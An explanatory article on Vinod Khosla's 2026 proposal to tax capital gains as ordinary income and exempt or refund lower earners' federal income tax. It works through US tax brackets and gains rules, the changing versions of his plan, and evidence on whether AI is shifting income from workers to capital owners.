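# Vinod Khosla's proposal to exempt 125 million Americans from income tax

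## How does the United States tax wages and capital gains?

Vinod Khosla is a Silicon Valley venture capitalist and an early investor in OpenAI. In February 2026 he proposed exempting up to 125 million Americans from federal income tax and replacing the lost revenue by taxing capital gains (profits on assets such as shares) like wages. He argued that AI will move income from workers to the owners of capital.

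Wage earners and investors pay tax under different rules, and Khosla's proposal would raise its revenue from the difference. The federal income tax is the national government's tax on individuals' yearly income. Wages are also subject to a payroll tax, which funds Social Security (mainly retirement pensions) and Medicare (mainly health insurance for people over 65), and most states have their own income tax. In *Summary of the Latest Federal Income Tax Data, Tax Year 2023*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, York and Kraschel report that the federal income tax brings in more than a quarter of all federal, state and local taxes, and payroll taxes about a fifth.

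### From wages to a tax bill

Americans report their income once a year on a tax return. A married couple usually files one return together, so there are fewer returns than people covered by them. For 2023, York and Kraschel counted 153.1 million returns, with nearly $15.2 trillion of income and $2.1 trillion of income tax.

To calculate income tax, a filer first adds up everything the law counts as income, such as wages, interest, dividends, business profits, and gains on assets sold. The filer then subtracts certain adjustments, such as up to $2,500 of student loan interest, to get adjusted gross income, or AGI. Official statistics sort returns by AGI, although it omits employer-paid health insurance, most government benefits, and any rise in the value of assets the owner has not sold.

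Next the filer subtracts the standard deduction, a flat amount. (People with large mortgage-interest payments or charitable gifts can list, or "itemize", those instead.) The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lists the 2026 amounts in its notice *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025): $16,100 for a single person, $32,200 for a married couple filing together, and $24,150 for a "head of household", typically a single parent. The remainder is taxable income, to which seven rates apply.

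| Rate in 2026 | Single person: taxable income above | Married couple: taxable income above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 |
| 12% | $12,400 | $24,800 |
| 22% | $50,400 | $100,800 |
| 24% | $105,700 | $211,400 |
| 32% | $201,775 | $403,550 |
| 35% | $256,225 | $512,450 |
| 37% | $640,600 | $768,700 |

Each rate applies only to the income inside its band. A single person with $50,500 of taxable income pays 22% on the last $100 and lower rates on the rest. Wages, interest and other income taxed under this schedule are called ordinary income. The rates come from a 2017 law that Congress made permanent in July 2025, while the dollar amounts change each year with inflation. For example, the deduction for a single person rises to $16,600 in 2027 (Higham, 2026, *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes*).

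A single worker with no children, $60,000 in wages and no other income or adjustments has an adjusted gross income of $60,000. Subtracting the $16,100 standard deduction leaves $43,900 of taxable income. The first $12,400 is taxed at 10%, or $1,240, and the remaining $31,500 at 12%, or $3,780. The worker's 2026 income tax is $5,020, or 8.4% of wages, although an additional dollar of wages would be taxed at 12%.

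Unlike the income tax, the payroll tax has no standard deduction, so it applies from the first dollar earned. The worker pays 6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare, and the employer pays the same, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*. On $60,000, the worker's half is $4,590, nearly as much as the income tax, and the two total $9,610. If the employer's $4,590 would otherwise have gone into pay, as economists commonly assume, the payroll tax costs this worker $9,180 a year, well over the income tax bill.

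At 2026 rates, a single worker without children owes more in payroll tax than in income tax at any wage below about $50,100, even counting only the worker's half of the payroll tax. At $30,000, the income tax is $1,420 and the worker's payroll tax is $2,295. Payroll tax is smaller relative to income tax for high earners because Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of wages in 2026. That ceiling rises almost every year with average wages, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. Medicare tax has no ceiling, and workers pay an additional 0.9% on wages above a threshold, which is $200,000 for a single person.

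Credits are subtracted last. They reduce the tax itself, dollar for dollar, whereas deductions reduce taxable income. The child tax credit is worth up to $2,200 a child in 2026. Up to $1,700 of that is refundable, meaning that the government can pay it in cash to a parent who owes too little income tax to use it. The earned income tax credit, a fully refundable supplement for low-paid workers, is worth up to $8,231 for a family with three or more children and up to $664 for a worker with none. A single worker without children gets nothing from it once income reaches $19,540, and the $60,000 worker gets neither credit.

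A single parent of two young children who earns the same $60,000 gets a larger deduction, which leaves $35,850 of taxable income and $3,948 of tax. Two child credits, worth $4,400 in total, cancel that tax and leave a refund of $452. Because this parent already pays no federal income tax, an exemption would bring little or nothing. The parent would still owe $4,590 of payroll tax.

The income tax averaged 14.1% of adjusted gross income (AGI) across all returns in 2023. York and Kraschel put the average at 3.7%, or $913 a return, for the half of returns with AGI below $53,801. Both figures for this half overstate the tax because they leave out the refundable part of credits.

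### From a gain to a tax bill

A capital gain is an asset's sale price minus its basis. For a share, the basis is normally the purchase price. For a building, it is the purchase price plus the cost of improvements, minus depreciation (the deductions the owner has already taken for wear).

The United States taxes a capital gain when the owner sells the asset. Someone who bought shares for $100 that are now worth $150 has an unrealized gain of $50 and owes no tax on it. When the owner sells, the gain is realized and the $50 counts toward that year's AGI. A founder's stake can therefore grow by billions of dollars over decades without any of the growth appearing on a tax return.

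How long the owner held the asset then decides the rate. If the period was a year or less, the gain is short-term and bears the same rates as wages. If it was longer, the gain is long-term and qualifies for what tax specialists call preferential rates, which also cover most dividends:

| Rate on long-term gains in 2026 | Single person: taxable income | Married couple: taxable income |
|---|---|---|
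| 0% | up to $49,450 | up to $98,900 |
| 15% | $49,451 to $545,500 | $98,901 to $613,700 |
| 20% | above $545,500 | above $613,700 |

The taxable income in this table includes the gain, added on top of any wages. Suppose the $60,000 worker also sells shares at a $5,000 profit. Taxable income rises from $43,900 to $48,900, still under the $49,450 threshold, so a long-term gain adds no tax. If the worker had owned the shares for only eleven months, the profit would have been taxed at 12%, or $600.

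Now suppose that a single person has no wages and lives on $60,000 of long-term gains. The standard deduction reduces taxable income to $43,900, as it did for the worker. All of it falls in the 0% band, and payroll tax does not apply to gains. The investor therefore owes no federal tax, compared with the $9,610 the worker owes on the same income.

Investors with high incomes also pay a 3.8% net investment income tax. It applies to either their net investment income or the amount by which their AGI (with a few modifications) exceeds $200,000 for a single person or $250,000 for a couple, whichever is smaller. A single person with $190,000 in wages and a $30,000 gain exceeds the threshold by $20,000 and pays 3.8% of that amount, or $760. According to the IRS, the tax covers capital gains, interest, dividends and rents, but generally not wages. The thresholds haven't changed since the tax took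 effect in 2013, so inflation makes more people subject to it each year.

The top federal rate on a long-term capital gain is 23.8%, made up of a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. The top income tax rate on wages is 37%. On an extra $1 million, a top-bracket investor therefore owes $238,000, and a top-bracket employee owes $370,000 in income tax. The employee also owes Medicare tax of 2.35% (1.45% plus 0.9% on high wages), or $23,500, and the employer owes another 1.45%, or $14,500. Because these Medicare taxes total 3.8%, the same as the investor's tax on investment income, the preference for capital gains is best measured as the 17-point difference between 20% and 37%.

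Ending the preference for long-term gains would tax them at the rate top-bracket investors already pay on short-term gains, which is 37% plus the 3.8% net investment income tax, or 40.8%. On a $1 million profit, a top-bracket investor now owes $408,000 if they sell after eleven months and $238,000 if they wait until the thirteenth month.

In 2023 the average income tax rate rose with income to 26.3% for the top 1% of returns, then fell to 23.6% for the 1,531 returns with more than $78.6 million of adjusted gross income. York and Kraschel do not explain the drop, but the lower tax rate on capital gains probably contributes to it, because gains make up a large part of income at that level.

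Investors benefit from waiting to sell because they keep earning returns on the tax they have not yet paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Indexing Capital Gains Taxes for Inflation* (2026) calculates how much of an investor's inflation-adjusted return goes to tax, assuming a 23.8% tax rate, 2% inflation and a share that pays no dividends. The tax takes 29.8% of that return if the investor sells after one year, 22.0% after ten years and 12.2% after thirty. The one-year figure is higher than 23.8% because the tax also applies to the part of the gain that only kept up with prices.

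If an investor holds a share until death, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain up to that point, because a rule called stepped-up basis resets an inherited asset's cost to its value at the owner's death.

### Why the rates differ

The usual justification for the lower rates is that they encourage long-term investment, according to Kiplinger's personal-finance guide *Capital Gains Tax Rates 2026-2027*. Some people also regard them as rough compensation for inflation, because US law does not adjust an asset's basis for rising prices. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an investor buys a share for $100 and sells it ten years later for $150. With inflation at 2% a year, $22 of the $50 gain only offsets rising prices, so the real gain is $28.

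The lower rate on capital gains roughly offsets inflation when a share bought for $100 sells for $150 and inflation accounts for $22 of the gain. A 20% tax on the full $50 gain is $10, and a 37% tax on the $28 real gain is $10.36. For fast-growing assets, the lower rate does much more than offset inflation. If the same share sold for $1,000, inflation would still account for only $22 of the gain, but the tax would be $180 at the lower rate, compared with about $325 if the real gain were taxed at 37%. Inflation therefore explains very little of the discount for early shares in a successful technology company.

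Before 1987, the law excluded part of a long-term gain from tax, which held the top rate to 20%. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended that preference and taxed gains as ordinary income, at up to 28%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026). Khosla's central idea of taxing gains like wages therefore has a precedent in American law, but the change was easier then because the same reform had cut the top rate on wages to 28%. Equal treatment today would mean a top rate of 37% on gains, before the 3.8% tax.

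President George H. W. Bush tried to bring the capital gains rate down again in 1990 and failed. Congress cut it to 20% in 1997 and to 15% in 2003. A law passed in early January 2013 set the present rates of 0%, 15% and 20%, restoring the 20% rate only for the highest incomes. The 3.8% tax, which Congress had enacted in the 2010 health care law, also took effect in 2013. The large tax laws of 2017 and 2025 did not change the rates on gains.

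The White House is now weighing a further cut to capital gains taxes. Senior officials planned to meet on December 4, 2026 to discuss how President Trump could adjust the basis of assets for inflation by executive action (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump's Team Is Weighing an Investor Tax Break*). As of December 3, no text of an order existed, and a 1992 Justice Department opinion holds that the Treasury cannot make this change by regulation. For assets held at least a year, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the adjustment would cost $955 billion over ten years if it covered assets people already own and $165 billion if it covered only new purchases.

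## What exactly did Khosla propose, and how has it changed?

Khosla has consistently proposed taxing capital gains like wages since February 2026, but he has changed how he would spend the revenue. In March he wanted to exempt everyone earning less than $100,000 from federal income tax. By June he wanted the money to go first to people whose jobs AI affects, with any remaining money used to refund the income tax of people earning less than $75,000.

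He has set all this out in social media posts, interviews and short articles, and many details are still open.

### Khosla and his stake in OpenAI

Khosla grew up in India and moved to the United States in 1976. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, then became a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins, where an investment in the network equipment maker Juniper Networks returned about 2,500 times the money put in. He now runs his own firm, Khosla Ventures. *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) put his net worth at $11.5 billion in March 2026. *Entrepreneur* later cited a Forbes estimate of $15 billion.

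Khosla Ventures was the first institutional investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to the interview transcript in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). OpenAI was then a nonprofit. Khosla said the investment was twice his largest initial investment in 40 years, and that he sent his investors an apology letter because he knew how foolhardy it looked. By the time of the interview, OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

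Khosla is an investor in OpenAI. Some headlines, such as Telecomlive's *OpenAI founder Vinod Khosla proposes*, wrongly call him a founder.

Khosla therefore stands to gain if AI makes the owners of capital richer. But Gioino (2026) points out in *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* that Khosla's tax proposal would cost him money, because venture capitalists make much of their money from capital gains. Khosla is a long-time donor to the Democratic Party, although he supports most of the Trump administration's policy on AI.

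### The first version: an exemption

On February 16, 2026, Khosla asked on X whether the government should end the "preferential treatment" of capital gains and tax them as ordinary income. He argued that AI would sharply reduce labor's share of the economy. He added that people with incomes above $10 million a year pay 40% of capital gains taxes, according to City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* (2026).

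The exemption came the next day. In a second post, which the technology site TechSpot reproduced in part, he wrote that the government could "easily eliminate bottom 125 million taxpayers from the tax rolls". The change would be revenue neutral, meaning that the government would collect as much as it does now. The money would come from taxing capital gains as ordinary income and from "a few other tweaks". He named three tax breaks to end:

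- **Loss carryovers**, which let investors use losses from past years to reduce tax on later gains.
- **Master limited partnerships**, or MLPs, which are businesses, mostly in oil and gas, whose shares trade on an exchange but which do not pay corporate income tax.
- **Tax-free borrowing against unrealized gains**, which lets wealthy people spend money without selling their shares and triggering the tax.

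Neither post gave an income limit or a start date, but Khosla gave both in the Fortune interview, released on March 5. He hoped the next presidential campaign would adopt the rule that "Nobody pays income tax below $100,000 a year, starting 2030." Under his plan, taxing capital gains as ordinary income would make up the lost revenue. He now counted "123 million people, or roughly that" who earn less than $100,000, and he predicted they would vote for a candidate who promised the exemption.

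Khosla was less definite about the tax on capital gains. He said at one point that all income should be ordinary income, and at another that the government could have "doubled capital gains tax or made it all uniform". Doubling the tax is a different policy from treating gains as ordinary income. It would raise today's rates of 0%, 15% and 20% to 0%, 30% and 40%, so investors in the lowest band would still pay nothing and those in the highest would pay slightly more than the 37% top rate on wages. Khosla called the change "just one idea", said he was working on a document with more detailed policies, and said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2040.

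*Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla has 'no plans to leave California'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Khosla opposes a proposed one-time California tax of 5% on billionaires' assets. He argued that it would raise money once but permanently drive away people who pay tax every year. He preferred a change to the federal capital gains tax.

On March 24, Khosla repeated the plan at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference for policymakers and technology executives. He returned to the figure of 125 million and described the beneficiaries as "anybody making $100,000 or less", Munis reported. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat on the same panel, did not take up the idea and said that Congress is "a little better at the near term".

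### The June version: displaced workers first

Khosla published a revised plan in his June 2026 Financial Times article, *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*. After 2028, the government would tax capital gains as ordinary income, which he estimated would raise about $400 billion a year. People selling their main home would keep a tax break up to a limit he did not specify, and so would owners of "legitimate" family farms. He described both groups as important voters to win over.

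The $400 billion would go first to people whose jobs AI affects, to replace part of their lost income. "Any remainder" would refund the federal income tax of roughly 75 million Americans who earn less than $75,000. Khosla put their total tax at about $75 billion, an average of $1,000 each. He wanted a plan that 75 million voters would support, roughly the number who voted for Donald Trump.

On these figures, a full refund would leave $325 billion a year for displaced workers. But displaced workers would be paid first, so the refund would shrink once their payments exceeded $325 billion and disappear at $400 billion. The March exemption did not depend on how many people lost their jobs.

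A single worker without children who earns $80,000 in wages owes $8,770 in federal income tax at 2026 rates. The March version would have cut that to zero, while the June version would leave it unchanged because the worker earns more than $75,000. The same worker earning $60,000 would have owed nothing under the March version. Under the June version, this worker would still owe $5,020, though they might get it back.

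Some people with modest investment income could end up worse off. A single retiree who lives on $60,000 of long-term gains owes no income tax today and would still have owed none under the March version. If the June version applied ordinary rates to the whole gain, the retiree would owe $5,020 and would depend on the refund to get it back.

Khosla still calls the plan revenue neutral, but the term now has to mean something different. Under the March version, higher taxes on gains would have replaced the income tax that exempt people stopped paying, leaving total taxes unchanged. Under the June version, much of the new money could fund payments to displaced workers. Total taxes would then rise, and the plan would be neutral only in that the government would pay out the increase.

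The June article also includes three longer-term measures:

- **A 20% levy on AI and robots.** After 2030, the government would introduce "token taxes" on AI computing and a tax on revenue from robots that replace workers. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which AI companies usually measure and price the use of their models.) Khosla wrote that he dislikes taxes on innovation but that this one would make up for lost payroll. He expects it to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years. The money would go first to the unemployed, and then to more people as AI profits grow.
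- **Near-free expert services.** Also after 2030, a federal program would offer everyone medical care, tutoring and legal aid, at a cost of "just a few dollars per citizen". Khosla argued that the savings would outweigh the cost.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** This is an investment fund that a government owns. It would hold shares in AI companies, so that every American would own part of them.

Khosla had already mentioned the wealth fund and the services to Fortune in March, citing the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as models for the wealth fund, but he called them "raw ideas" with "plenty of flaws". OpenAI proposed a similar public fund in an April policy paper, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*.

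### Which version is current?

The Financial Times article is the most recent dated version with specific terms, so it is the best guide to what Khosla now proposes. In a Wall Street Journal video interview released in early July, *Tech Billionaire Vinod Khosla Wants to Pay More Taxes*, he repeated the central idea of taxing all gains as ordinary income. He said that the lower rate on gains made sense when investment was scarce and that "We don't have that problem today", according to the Australian news site Capital Brief. In the remarks Capital Brief quoted, he did not mention an exemption or a refund.

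*Refounding America*, an essay Khosla wrote for the technology news site The Information, is probably another version of the June plan. Its first sentence is almost identical to the second sentence of the Financial Times article, and the site lists capital gains, robotics, unemployment and the social safety net among the essay's topics.

| | February posts | March interview and forum | June article |
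|---|---|---|---|
| Who would stop paying income tax | "Bottom 125 million taxpayers" | 123 million to 125 million people | About 75 million people, through a refund, if money remains |
| Income threshold | None given | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Start date | None given | 2030 | After 2028 for capital gains; after 2030 for the AI levy |
| Funding | Capital gains taxed as ordinary income; ending some other tax breaks | Capital gains taxed as ordinary income | Capital gains taxed as ordinary income, with exceptions for homes and farms; later, a 20% levy on AI and robots |
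| Who gets the money first | Exempt taxpayers | Exempt taxpayers | People whose employment AI affects |

The 125 million figure comes from the February and March versions. The June plan would help at most 75 million people through the refund, plus an unknown number of displaced workers.

### His figures

Khosla's numerical claims fall into two groups. Some describe taxes and taxpayers today, and official statistics can test them. Others are forecasts.

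| Subject | Khosla's claim | When he made it |
|---|---|---|
| People exempt | 125 million taxpayers | February and March |
| People earning less than $100,000 | About 123 million | March |
| Share of capital gains taxes from people with incomes above $10 million | 40% | February and March |
| Share of capital gains that go to people earning more than $10 million | About 40% | June |
| Revenue from taxing capital gains as ordinary income | About $400 billion a year | June |
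| People earning less than $75,000 who would get a refund | About 75 million, who pay about $75 billion | June |
| Revenue from the AI and robot levy | $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years | June |
| Total yearly funds by the late 2030s, if AI disruption is high | Nearly $1 trillion | June |
| Labor's part of US economic output | $15 trillion, most of which "will mostly go away" | March |
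| Jobs that AI will be able to do | 80% by about 2030 | March |
| Work that AI will do | 80% of the valuable work in 80% of jobs | June |
| Cost of living in 2040 | $30,000, or perhaps $10,000, will buy more than $100,000 does today | March |
| Prices | The economy will be deflationary by 2035 | June |
| New work | 50 million Americans could become "micro-entrepreneurs" by 2035 | June |

Khosla used the 40% figure in February for the share of capital gains taxes paid by people with incomes above $10 million, but in June for their share of the gains themselves. Their share of the taxes should be larger than their share of the gains, because they pay a higher rate on their gains than most other investors do. Khosla did not cite a source for either figure in the posts or the article.

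### What he left open

Khosla has not said whether the income limit applies to each person or to each tax return. If the $100,000 limit applied to each person, a married couple without children who each earn $60,000 would both be exempt. If it applied to their joint return, their combined $120,000 would exceed the limit, and they would owe $10,040 at 2026 rates. The June limit of $75,000 is unclear in the same way. The 125 million figure is also unclear, because he has used it for both "taxpayers" and "people", while official statistics count returns.

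It is also unclear what counts as income. A single person with $110,000 in wages and no other income has an adjusted gross income of $110,000, but only $93,900 of taxable income after the standard deduction. This person would be exempt only if the proposal means taxable income.

Khosla's remark at the forum suggests that people earning $100,000 or less would pay no income tax and everyone else would pay as they do now. In that case, a single worker whose wages rose from $100,000 to $100,001 would owe about $13,170. The government could avoid this by exempting the first $100,000 of everyone's income or by phasing out the exemption, but either change would cost more. Khosla has not said which he prefers.

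Khosla has sometimes described the benefit too broadly. He told Fortune that the plan would make "all taxes go away" for people under the threshold, but he has proposed exempting them only from income tax. Payroll tax and state income taxes would presumably remain.

Khosla has not said whether the 3.8% net investment income tax would remain on top of ordinary rates, or whether dividends would lose their lower rates too, although his statement that "All income is ordinary income" implies that they would. Neither the February list nor the June article mentions ending stepped-up basis, which lets gains escape income tax at death. Of the three tax breaks he listed in February, he criticized only loss carryovers in June, so it is unclear whether he still wants to end the other two.

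The June plan gives priority to people whose employment AI has affected, but Khosla did not say how the government would identify them, what share of their lost income it would replace, or for how long. He set the levy's rate at 20% but did not explain whether it would apply to what AI companies charge, their computing costs, or some other amount.

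## Is AI moving income from workers to owners of capital?

Income in the United States is moving from workers to owners of capital. The shift began two decades before modern AI, though, and job losses to AI explain little of it so far. Khosla's case for his tax plan therefore depends mostly on what happens next. It has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most paid work.
2. Employers use it to replace workers.
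3. The labor share, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers, falls.
4. A tax system that depends on wages raises less money and becomes less fair.

### What Khosla predicts

Khosla has kept his 80% figure but moved the date about 20 years earlier. In Khosla Ventures' *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a 2024 essay, he estimated that AI could possibly do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs within 25 years, or by about 2049. By July 2025 he expected AI to be able to do this within five years, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 he gave the figure as "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", from about 2030. The two fractions are consistent only if he still meant 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which is 64%, or about two-thirds, of all work.

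These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Khosla wrote in the 2024 essay that some societies may not let AI do a job even when it can, and that adoption may be much slower than technical progress. For the next decade he mostly expected professionals to supervise four or five AI "interns" and get two to five times as much done. He told Fortune that German companies, which have workers on their boards, are unlikely to let AI replace jobs, but that Chinese companies will.

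Khosla expects heavy job losses eventually. Fortune (2026) reported that he predicted "massive job dislocation" at the Hill and Valley Forum in March, and that he said "Maybe, maybe not. I don't know" about whether new kinds of jobs would appear. In his essay, he doubts that history will repeat itself because he expects this change to be much faster than the decline of farm work, which took three generations. Farming employed more than 40% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970.

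The 2030 date is most plausible for work done at a computer, where AI agents already complete many software tasks on their own. The essay includes farm and assembly-line work among the jobs AI could do, but it puts robots perhaps five to ten years behind AI software. On that schedule, if AI could do most office work in 2030, it could not do most physical work until 2035 to 2040.

Even if AI makes a kind of work cheaper, total spending on it may not fall, because people may buy more of it. Khosla's example is American doctors, who together earn $300 billion to $400 billion a year. If AI cut the cost of medical expertise by 90%, patients would have to use ten times as much of it to keep spending level. He thought demand for preventive and mental health care might grow a lot, but that cheaper orthopedic care would not lead to more broken legs, and that no company would want ten times as many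 audits.

### Are employers replacing workers?

AI is displacing some workers, but on a small scale compared with Khosla's forecast. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2026 that AI was reducing US employment by about 16,000 jobs a month. That is 192,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% of the 160 million or so jobs on American payrolls. At a constant pace, losing 80% of those jobs would take more than 600 years. Khosla expects the pace to rise steeply, so the estimate doesn't refute him, but his forecast does require a very large acceleration.

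Young workers in occupations exposed to AI seem to have lost the most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to other occupations, even after accounting for changes at each employer. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall.

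*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours across 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records. Both studies cover a period before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so they are a poor guide to 2026.

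Call centers are a useful test because chatbots can do much of the work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers in its contact centers and business process firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

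Most employers had noticed little effect from AI by early 2026. In a survey of thousands of senior executives, 90% said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years (Fortune, 2026). Khosla might expect software engineers to suffer early, but the trading firm Citadel Securities found that demand for them had risen 11% in a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). Beginners could still be struggling if companies now prefer experienced engineers.

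Layoff announcements are imperfect evidence of AI's effect on jobs because employers choose which reason to give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts these announcements, found that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5%. Even that share may be too high, because a company that hired too many people or has weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this "AI washing". But layoff counts miss cases where companies quietly stop hiring beginners.

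Machines don't yet appear to be replacing workers in large numbers across the economy. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades in early December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Large-scale replacement should also raise output per hour quickly, since companies would need fewer hours of human work to produce as much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1% increase over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the average since the 1940s. Growth in the third quarter alone was higher, at 3.6%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but quarterly growth varies a lot.

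### What share of income do workers receive?

The labor share is at or near its lowest level on record. The exact figure depends on who counts as a worker and what counts as income. Two federal agencies publish the main measures.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the labor share by dividing workers' pay and benefits by the value that businesses outside farming add, meaning their sales minus what they buy from other businesses. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The BLS later revised it to 52.8% (BLS, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

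Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times, and 2026 is on course for the smallest yearly share in nearly a century. Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production, including wages, profits and rents. Analysts calculate the share using pay and benefits data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department.

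| | BLS labor share | Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the economy | Businesses outside farming | Everything, including government, farms and housing |
| Self-employed people | Part of their income counts as pay for work | None of their income counts as pay for work |
| Recent figure | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |

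One reason for the gap is self-employment. The BLS counts part of a self-employed plumber's earnings as pay for work, while the broader measure counts all of them as business income. Housing also widens the gap, because gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and almost none of that is pay for work. Government narrows it, because most of what government adds to national income is its employees' pay. The two figures are therefore consistent with each other, but the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

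Khosla says labor accounts for $15 trillion of the American economy. By the broader measure, labor receives 49.6% of an economy of about $33 trillion, or $16.4 trillion, so his figure is slightly low but reasonable.

Pay can rise while the labor share falls. If total income grows by 8% and pay by 6%, workers have more money but a smaller share. Corporate profits have grown faster than pay. According to the BEA, they rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first.

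Both measures also leave out capital gains, the kind of income that Khosla most wants to tax. National accounts don't count these gains even when the owner has sold the asset. When investors bid up the shares of AI companies, the owners become richer but the labor share doesn't change, so the official figures understate how much owners are gaining. The figures can also overstate it, because both measures are taken before depreciation. A data center's chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the money set aside to replace them counts toward capital's share even though shareholders can't spend it.

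The owners of capital are a fairly small group. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2%. Households between the middle and the top tenth own only 17% of publicly traded shares by value, and middle-class families live mainly on their paychecks.

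### How much of the fall comes from AI?

For most of the twentieth century, economists treated the labor share as roughly constant. In 1961, the British economist Nicholas Kaldor listed its stability among the basic facts of economic growth. Electricity, assembly lines and early computers all destroyed jobs, but workers moved into other jobs and their pay rose with output, so their share of it stayed about the same. People who expect AI to follow this pattern can cite half a century of American data. According to Barr, the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War.

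The pattern broke in about 2001. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a BLS figure of 63.9% for early 2000, which makes the fall since then about 11 percentage points. BLS has since revised its series, so the comparison is approximate. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least roughly 7 of the 11 points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT existed.

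Barr named three explanations that research supports: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by a few companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. He added that changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

AI could matter more to the latest part of the decline, which Barr described as particularly steep, but job losses on the scale Goldman Sachs estimated are too small to explain it. Pay and benefits average about $100,000 per job, so they total about $19 billion a year for 192,000 jobs. If all of that went to profits and none of the workers found another job, the labor share would fall by about 0.06 percentage points. The BLS measure fell by 0.9 points, from 53.7% to 52.8%, in one quarter in the spring of 2026.

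Inflation probably explains much of that quarter's fall. The labor share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price, so it falls when prices rise faster than unit labor costs. Growth figures from BEA (2026) imply that prices across the economy rose at an annual rate of about 6.4% in the second quarter, or 1.6% within the quarter. If unit labor costs had stayed flat, that alone would have reduced the labor share by 1.6%, close to the actual fall of 1.7% (0.9 points out of 53.7). Pay often catches up with inflation after a delay, so part of the drop may reverse. The reversal hadn't begun in the third quarter, when unit labor costs fell by 0.7%, so the labor share must have fallen again unless prices also fell.

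AI can also move income toward owners without replacing workers. Companies that sell chips and computing power earn large profits from the AI boom, and those profits raise capital's share of income even if every customer keeps all its staff. Employees who fear that AI could replace them may also accept smaller raises. Neither effect would appear in an estimate of lost jobs, and either could be larger than the $19 billion. The evidence is too limited to say how much of the recent decline is due to AI.

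### Could $10,000 buy more than $100,000 does today?

Khosla forecasts that a dollar will buy ten times as much by 2040. He assumes that AI and robots will do nearly all work for almost nothing, and that competition will force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Food, education and health care, except for procedures such as heart surgery, would be nearly free, and a household robot would cost a few hundred dollars a month. He admits housing is the hardest problem. The 2024 essay makes the same tenfold claim, that $40,000 will buy more than $400,000 did in 2024, but places it at least 25 years away.

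For $10,000 in 2040 to buy as much as $100,000 did in 2026, prices would have to fall by about 15% every year for 14 years. For $30,000, Khosla's more cautious figure, they would have to fall by about 8% a year. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.6% without food and energy, according to the BEA. In his June article, Khosla expects the economy to become deflationary by 2035. If prices held steady until then, they would have to fall by 37% a year for the next five years to reach the $10,000 figure.

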